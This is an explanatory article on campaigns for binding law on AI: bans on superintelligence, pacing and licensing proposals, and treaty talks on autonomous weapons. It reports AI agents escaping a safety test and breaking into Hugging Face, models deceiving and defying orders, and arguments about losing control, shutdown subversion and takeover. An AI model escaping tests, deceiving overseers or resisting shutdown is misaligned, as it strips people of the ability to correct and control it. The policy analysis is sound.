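# Calls for hard legal limits on AI development and on AI in weapons targeting

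## What a hard legal limit is, and how the two campaigns began

Two campaigns are asking governments for binding law on artificial intelligence (AI). The campaign over AI development wants limits on building the most capable systems. Its proposals range from a compulsory slowdown to a ban on machines that would surpass people at nearly every mental task. The campaign over AI weapons wants a treaty on weapons that pick their own targets, which would prohibit some and restrict the rest. Some of its supporters also want rules for software that helps soldiers decide whom to attack. The weapons campaign dates from 2012 and the development campaign reached a wide public in 2023, but neither has yet won the law it asks for.

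### Binding limits and their substitutes

A hard legal limit is a rule in a law or treaty that forbids or caps an activity and carries penalties. A recent example is the ban in the European Union's AI Act on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to the wording reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it covers marketing, deploying or using an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Under *Chapter XII* of the Act, a company that breaks such a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

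Legal penalties do not stop an activity immediately. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too short to judge enforcement, but the operators immediately became liable to fines and regulators gained grounds to act.

Much of what people call AI governance has no such penalty behind it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). The original version, from September 2023, required the company to add stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards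 in place in time. This commitment resembled a hard limit, except that Anthropic could rewrite it, and did so in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge to pause, partly because executives saw little sense in binding themselves while competitors raced ahead.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that Washington had moved slowly on safety, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy sets public goals "rather than being hard commitments", and by July the company had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Supporters of binding law can cite this change as evidence, because a promise that depends on what rivals do is weakest when competition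 is closest. Opponents can reply that if the developer often could not tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold, a regulator may struggle to do better.

Governments also write voluntary frameworks. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed officials to design one for advanced models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

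The usual soft instrument between states is a political declaration, which governments endorse without taking on legal duties. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that 35 of them signed up to 20 principles that day, including human responsibility over AI-powered weapons. The total had reached 40 by the time RSIS, a Singapore research school, published *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), but neither the United States nor China had signed. More than 60 countries had endorsed the previous summit's text. A researcher who advised on the process told Waldersee that some governments were uneasy about the more concrete policies in the new text, even though it was not binding.

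### Frontier AI, training computation and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Because these systems change, any law regulating them has to say how to identify them. Under the June 2026 order, officials are to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

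Another way is to measure how much arithmetic went into making the system. A developer trains a language model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Each single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts the total at about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text:

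total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would therefore need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers like this number because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests can be run only once a model exists. A rule that applies above a certain total uses a compute threshold ("compute" is the field's word for computation). However, the total measures the size of the training run and only indirectly measures what the finished system can do.

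Artificial superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist, but several leading companies say they intend to build it. Bills define it differently, and a loose definition could be disputed in court.

### One strike, told two ways

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A targeting decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a human who decides whether to attack. A hypothetical strike shows how similar the two can be.

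Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher that is shelling a town from somewhere in a wide valley. With an autonomous weapon, the crew loads a description of the launcher into a small armed drone, draws a boundary around the valley, sets a two-hour limit and launches it. The drone compares every vehicle it detects with the description. After forty minutes it finds a match beside a barn and dives at it. The crew chose the kind of target, the area and the time limit, but no person chose the particular vehicle or the exact place and time of the strike.

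In another case, the same recognition software runs on a computer at headquarters. It sorts through video from unarmed drones and intercepted phone signals and lists six suspected positions, with the barn at the top and a score of 87%. An officer looks at the footage and approves the strike, and an artillery crew fires. The launcher, the barn and the software are the same, but here a person decided to attack this target. One of the main disputes over military AI is how much that decision is worth if the officer has twenty seconds and a hundred more entries waiting. Most treaty proposals on autonomous weapons would cover the armed drone but not the headquarters computer.

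The army has legal duties in both versions. The core rules on attacks in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, appear in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

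These duties depend on facts that change by the minute. If a family takes shelter in the barn, the officer at headquarters may see them on the screen and stop. The drone crew had to make its judgement before launch, for every place in the valley where the drone might find a match over two hours. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of this body of law, warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of these weapons probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. It accepts that existing law restricts these weapons, but argues that the law "does not provide all the answers". It proposes a two-tier approach that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use.

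### The treaty where the weapons talks take place

Governments have discussed this mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The parties can negotiate more protocols. Campaigners often point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which UNODA describes as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it.

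The CCW decides by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons there since 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) sets out the group's later mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This meant the states agreed to draft something without agreeing that it would be legally binding.

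### From killer robots to the pause letter

The weapons campaign began with a few worried specialists, who set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. According to Stop Killer Robots, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012 and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A month later Human Rights Watch, one of the seven, and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case for a ban. The coalition launched publicly in London in April 2013 and demanded a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) warned that investment, technical momentum and new military doctrine would soon make the weapons impossible to stop.

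Governments then took up the issue quickly by diplomatic standards. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for national moratoria, and on 30 May 2013 twenty states spoke on the subject at the Human Rights Council. Only the United Kingdom publicly opposed a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient. In November the CCW's members agreed to hold the first UN talks devoted to these weapons, a four-day meeting of experts in 2014. Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* describes applause and "a collective sigh of relief", because a single objection could have blocked the plan. The campaigners conceded that the mandate looked "underwhelming and unambitious" on paper, but were convinced that it would lead to a treaty.

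AI researchers added their support on 28 July 2015, when Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along". Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, helped to organise it. The institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) eventually had 34,378 signatories. Its definition of autonomous weapons included armed quadcopters that hunt for people meeting set criteria, but not cruise missiles or piloted drones for which humans make every targeting decision.

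The signatories argued that if one major power pushed ahead, others would race to follow. They expected the weapons to become cheap, because they need no rare materials, and to spread through black markets to terrorists and warlords. They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". But a treaty is hard to enforce against weapons that anyone can build from ordinary parts, and the letter doesn't say how to solve that problem.

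Nearly eight years later, the same institute turned to AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, drew 31,810 signatures. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power, but they did not want to stop AI research in general. The letter did not say how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". It gave no figure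 in FLOP, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took.

No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The measures that followed were mostly weaker than that. Anthropic published its scaling policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). His successor revoked it on his first day in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*). California, New York and the EU later began to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but a company can meet these legal duties and still train larger models. It is hard to credit the letter with any of this, since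 Anthropic gives other reasons for its own policy.

The letter did provide a template for later demands. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, distinguishes the letter from the center's own one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published the same year, which was meant to show agreement about the danger and proposed no policy. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute demanded a prohibition in its *Statement on Superintelligence*.

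### What the campaigns share, and where they part

The two campaigns share many supporters. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed both the 2015 letter on AI weapons and the 2023 pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute listed him among the pause letter's early signatories, alongside the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quoted both the institute's Max Tegmark and the director of Stop Killer Robots after a CCW conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. But people who support limits on AI weapons do not always support limits on AI development. The 2015 signatories included Demis Hassabis and 21 of his colleagues at Google DeepMind, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). DeepMind was one of the labs that the 2023 signatories wanted to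 stop.

The arguments also overlap. Both letters describe a race that no participant can safely quit on its own, and both cite things humanity has already agreed to forgo. The 2015 letter cites chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and the 2023 pause letter cites human cloning and germline editing. Both object to handing over decisions that belong to people, in the first case to machines on the battlefield and in the second to "unelected tech leaders".

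But the rules would bind different parties. Limits on development would fall mainly on a handful of companies with vast computing centres, and a national parliament can pass them, although rivals abroad may not follow. Limits on weapons would fall on armies, which is why that campaign has spent over a decade in treaty talks. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that now has more than 300 member organisations, asked in 2013 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons but now seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" them, according to its *About Us* page.

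The largest difference between the two campaigns is whether the technology already exists. In 2013 American diplomats could still call autonomous weapons "future systems", but the ICRC now calls them "already a reality". Campaigners can therefore point to actual wars, but they must also persuade armies to give up or restrict something they own. Superintelligence has not been built, so nobody would have to give it up, but campaigners also can't show harm it has done. This may change, as the systems "more powerful than GPT-4" that the 2023 signatories hoped to hold back are now everyday products.

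## The case for banning superintelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the case for banning one is an argument about what would probably happen if someone did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, has worked on this argument for longer than most. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote a book making the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators, make the case more briefly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks made today's systems possible, also support a ban.

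### The argument in four premises

1. Leading developers intend to build AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.
2. No known method can reliably control such a system.
3. If people lost control of one, they might be unable to undo the harm, which could extend to human extinction.
4. Companies will not hold back voluntarily while they compete with one another.

The holders conclude that governments should prohibit superintelligence, at least until the second premise stops being true.

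The first premise needs little defence because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, many of the leading AI companies openly aim to reach superintelligence within about ten years. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quoted President Trump as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The companies may not succeed, but supporters of a ban can answer that if superintelligence is impossible, a law against it would do no harm. This is true only if the law does not restrict ordinary AI.

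The second premise is harder to establish. A language model's behaviour comes from training, not from rules engineers write line by line, and researchers can only partly predict from the model's parameters what it will do in a new situation. To correct bad behaviour, developers have people or other models rate the outputs, then train the system on the ratings. This depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Raters often couldn't do this for a system that outperformed them at everything, much as a beginner at chess can't tell which of two grandmaster moves is the blunder.

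Yudkowsky and Soares add that training rewards behaviour, so a system may acquire goals that lead to good behaviour in training and quite different behaviour afterwards. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more money, more computers and no off switch. A system could therefore push people aside without being hostile to them.

Failures in today's models are indirect evidence for this premise. They show that developers have not solved control for weaker systems, which is some reason to doubt that they will soon solve it for stronger ones, though the problem may still be solvable. Optimists expect control methods to improve along with the models, partly because AI can now do some of the research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can test a method only on systems they can still switch off, and that it would then have to work the first time on a system they can't.

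That reply depends on the third premise. Regulators usually learn from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer changes the part. A system that nobody could stop would leave no chance to do this. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is sponsoring a ban in the US Congress, compares the danger to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic, according to Roll Call. But the world recovered from Chernobyl and from past pandemics, so his comparison is milder than MIRI's claim.

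Supporters also disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier U.S. Senate bill by Sanders, quotes Hinton as seeing a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods.

Even Hinton's lower figure of 10% would justify drastic measures. If a ban cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would save an expected 400 million lives, or 5% of about 8 billion people, without counting future generations. However, the 10% is one scientist's judgement, and nobody knows how to measure the risk. The estimate also depends on how much a ban would lower it. A ban that only careful companies obeyed might not lower it at all, which is why MIRI's researchers have drafted an international agreement.

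The fourth premise has the most direct evidence, including Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill also record conditional offers of restraint from two company heads. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. If every company is waiting for the others, a government may have to act first.

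But this premise supports binding law in general, which could include a licensing system. The second premise matters most because it turns a call for regulation into a call for a ban. If developers had a reliable way to control a superintelligence, a regulator could require them to use it and license those who did. But without one, no applicant can meet the most important condition for a licence, and an honest regulator would have to refuse them all.

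### The Statement on Superintelligence

In its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute put the demand into a single sentence. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should keep until there is:

1. "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and
2. "strong public buy-in".

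Both conditions have to hold. The first corresponds to the premise about control. The second rests on an idea outside the four premises, that people are entitled to refuse a technology that would change their lives this much. It would therefore keep the ban in place if the public still objected, even after scientists had solved the control problem.

The institute does not say how to judge whether either condition has been met. It names no body that could declare a consensus, and "buy-in" might mean opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence will be safe before anyone had one to examine. Supporters can say that this is a fair burden on people who want to build something so dangerous, while opponents can say that nobody could ever meet it and that the ban is therefore permanent in practice.

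The third premise is the reason to ban development and not just release. If only release were banned, a company could still train and test a superintelligence on its own computers, and according to MIRI, people could lose control of it there.

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Hinton among the first signatories. Bengio and Steve Wozniak also signed. An undated count by the institute gives 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as its 2023 pause letter drew, and the total may have grown since. About 5,000 of the counted signatures came from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

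People with little else in common could all sign the sentence because it gives no reasons. The institute's introduction to it lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction, and a signatory need share only one. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that many people accept the four premises, but better evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines.

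### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed attempt to write the demand into American law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

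The Sanders-Casar bill is meant to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to the press release that announced it, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders also cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar objected to letting companies set their own rules. They currently make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, and Roll Call quoted him as saying that this "is not how this works in any other industry".

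The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced" AI, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

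A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A training run of that size is not large by current standards. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The pause would stop companies from training new models with an amount of computation that at least one of them used more than three years ago. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure for a much milder purpose, to identify developers that must assess and reduce serious risks.

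The pause has no end date, and its length would depend largely on the president. A department cannot be fully staffed until the president nominates its leaders and Congress funds it. An administration that disliked the law could prolong the pause by neglecting the department, although the companies would then have a strong reason to lobby for quick appointments.

Stan reported that after the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development began and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. According to Sanders and Casar's published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of capabilities such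 as subverting a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

People who tried to violate or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

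### What the definition would catch

The definition of superintelligence matters because 20 years in prison are at stake, and the sponsors have published two versions. Sanders and Casar's summary, released with the announcement, covers systems that "match or exceed" people's mental performance in "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Under the text introduced three weeks later, as Stan described it, a system must outperform humans in most domains or tasks to count.

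Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 varied mental tasks. The model does at least as well as an average adult on 80 of them, clearly better than that adult on 60, and better than a specialist on 20. It is illegal under the summary's wording, because 80 tasks out of 100 is surely a broad range. Under the introduced bill's wording, it is illegal if "human" means an average adult, since 60 is most of 100, but legal if "human" means a specialist.

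The numbers are invented, but current models are in roughly this position. They write working software, prove theorems and answer medical and legal questions better than most people can. The summary's wording would quite plausibly ban several products now on sale. The wording of the bill as introduced is narrower, but a prosecutor could still argue that it covers them, and the result would depend on which humans and tasks the court used for the comparison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not tell people clearly what it forbids, so the sponsors have their own reason to specify those humans and tasks.

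The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its test scores. In the summary, disempowerment includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Undermining" is vague and might cover a model that helped run a large disinformation campaign. The rest of the clause is closer to what MIRI fears than any comparison of test scores. However, a regulator could not safely test for this ability by letting a system try, and would have to infer it from smaller experiments.

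Casar gave a third description in a broadcast transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, where he called superintelligence AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This defines superintelligence by whether people can control it, which would classify some systems differently than a definition based on performance. A model might beat people at most tasks and still stop when an engineer cuts the power, while a fairly simple program that copied itself across thousands of computers might be very hard to turn off. The argument for a ban is about control, but the first part of the legal definition measures ability, probably because ability is easier to test.

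The bill also refers to "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call described this provision as a ban on systems that display such traits, but Stan described self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. A ban on the traits would reach much further than the ban on superintelligence itself, whereas a list of warning signs would help inspectors decide where to look.

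Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is hard to dismiss because Casar, in the same transcript, complained of companies "admitting that their models have escaped human control or defied human orders", which is a claim about models that exist now. If deceiving people is enough to make a system illegal, current models could be illegal too, because researchers have repeatedly caught them doing it in tests.

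Supporters can partly answer this objection, because they want the most advanced development to stop for a time anyway, and a rule that catches the newest models does part of what they intend. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. But pausing new training is different from making an existing product a crime, which the sponsors have not asked for. They could remove much of the problem by treating the precursor traits only as grounds for inspection and by specifying which humans and which tasks the comparison covers.

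Some individuals inside the industry support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

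Some people who share the sponsors' worry want something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". On the day they announced their bill, two other members of the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines on the safe use of AI agents. Fortune described the ban as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on even milder rules.

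### The data-centre moratorium

Six months earlier, on 25 March 2026, Sanders had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee.

Most of the definition rests on physical features that an inspector could check in an afternoon, which makes it easier to apply than a definition of superintelligence. A site counts as an AI data centre if its maximum power exceeds 20 megawatts and its equipment either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. But the definition is too wide. A weather service's supercomputer that drew 25 megawatts and used liquid cooling would count, even if nobody ever trained a language model on it. Any site "used for the development or operation of artificial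 intelligence models at scale" also counts, whatever its size, and the bill does not define "at scale".

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The government would have to review AI products before release to make sure they were safe and effective and did not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things. Policies would have to share the companies' wealth with the public and prevent AI from displacing workers. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. They would have to provide union jobs, receive no subsidies and get the consent of nearby communities.

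Only the first of these conditions has much to do with superintelligence. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez defended the bill by citing surveillance of Americans, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. A company that could prove its models were perfectly controllable would still be unable to build data centers. Someone who accepts all four premises might welcome the bill as a way to slow AI development, but the premises don't justify most of its provisions.

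The moratorium would also only partly slow AI development. Its main effect would be to stop computing power in the United States from growing. Existing data centres could keep running, so companies could keep training more capable models on the chips they already had, and better training methods would let them get more out of those chips. The bill sets no fine or prison term for building in breach of the moratorium, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance.

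The bill would require the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries seem to have laws on product approval, job protection and local consent like those on Sanders's list, so in practice this would end most American exports of AI chips. Other countries would have equally strong reasons to copy the laws and to buy chips elsewhere.

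### The British bill and the government's refusal

Britain's proposal is closer to the Statement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence "within the UK and beyond", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) groups it with the American bill as a response to the fear of AI escaping human control.

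A British ban would matter more than the size of the country's AI industry suggests, because Google DeepMind is based in London. But Google could move the work to California, and a British law would not cover OpenAI's or Anthropic's research there. Sobel's supporters therefore describe the bill as a first step towards international rules. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported this on 8 September, the day Sobel was due to present the bill.

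The government refused to support the bill from the start, though Figueiredo wrote that ministers were still open to narrower measures against risks to national security. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the ban. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A month later, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

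The bill has very little chance of passing without the government's help. It is a private member's bill, meaning a backbench MP introduced it, and Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The Commons considers most of them on a few Fridays a year, and those low on the list often get no debate. Sobel's bill was scheduled for its second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November.

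MPs probably did not debate it that day. On 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described the first Commons debate on the subject as still to come. Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, wants the government to restrict development of superintelligent AI and seek an international agreement. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had expected him to make that case in the chamber on the evening of 26 October, so the Commons may have postponed his debate. A minister must reply to a debate of this kind, but the debate cannot advance Sobel's bill.

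## The case for mandatory pacing and licensing instead of a ban

Many people who doubt that AI companies will hold back voluntarily still oppose a ban. They want a law that lets companies build more capable systems, but only as fast as they can make those systems safe. Supporters call this pacing and usually pair it with a form of licensing, in which an agency or its approved testers can refuse permission to train or release a model. The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would be among the first to fall under such a law.

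### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. SmarterX lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

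The letter asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning research in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Two of the companies it concerned officially supported the letter, whereas the 2023 pause letter asked for much more and its main targets ignored it.

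News from Anthropic and OpenAI had given the signatories new reasons to worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face.

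### What Amodei proposes

Amodei (2026) cites the same two developments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. He also argues that a swarm of agents that behaved as badly as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but were more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

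Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how these failures arise and try to prevent them. He believes "an extra year or two" of this work could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because they doubt that methods tested on systems people can still switch off will work on one they can't.

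The September essay set out a broad plan, in which outside evaluators would work inside the companies, democratic countries would govern the pace together, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for a federal law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

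1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the dangers each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and could block both a public release and training inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the company with an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do.
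4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** Above set levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

In June Amodei had asked only for regulators to have power over releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted regulators to block or reverse the release of any model that failed safety standards. The November outline also covers what happens before release. That is a large step, because companies usually treat training as their own business, but it fits the Hugging Face case, where a rule about releases would not have applied because the agents escaped during an internal test.

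*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei sees two ways to slow AI development. A regulator could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block new models until the safeguards are ready. He prefers the second option because it would give companies a reason to develop safer technology. He suggests that Congress could give the decision to an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

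### How fast the cycle is turning

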